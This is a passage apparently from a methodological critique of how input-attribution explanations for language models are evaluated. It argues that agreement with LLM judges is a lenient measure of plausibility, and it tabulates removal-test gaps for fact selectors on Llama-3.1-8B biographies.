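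One example prompt contains a question about the right fuel for a Nissan Versa. The two judges, Gemini and a GPT-4o model, both gave 0.7 to the question, 0.3 to "Please explain like I'm five" and nothing to the opening words, "fuel octane". ESCI gave those words 0.88. The judges agree exactly, but only deleting or changing "fuel octane" would show whether the response depended on it.

The agreement measure is also lenient. It counts a hit if the judge gave the method's top sentence either the highest or second-highest distinct score. In a two-sentence prompt, every choice is a hit. Every choice is also a hit in a longer prompt if the judge gives one sentence all the weight, because the second-highest score is then zero.

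Rezaee and colleagues also ran removal tests on biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They gave Llama only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and measured how much better it reproduced the original sentence with the selected facts. The table compares this gap to agreement with Gemma, one of the judges.

| Who or what selected the facts | Agreement with Gemma (%) | Gap in meaning | Gap in exact wording |
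|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 99 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Llama | 81 | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Mistral | 68 | 0.050 | −0.064 |
| LIME, text only | 52 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Gemini | 45 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 43 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Random | – | −0.244 | −0.180 |

Apart from random selection, the three selectors that agree most with Gemma have the smallest gaps in meaning. Llama's choices do little better than random ones on exact wording, even though Llama was explaining its own output. Word matching does far better there, presumably because the biographies repeat the wording of the facts. The ranking of selectors depends on the measure, but agreement with another language model predicts neither measure well. Such agreement therefore tests plausibility, as it did when GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the expected evidence.

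A weakness of the removal tests is that Llama often wrote something that implied the original sentence even without the selected facts, which Rezaee and colleagues attribute to its memory. Replacing a real birthplace in the list with an invented one would reduce this problem, since Llama could learn the invented birthplace only from the prompt.
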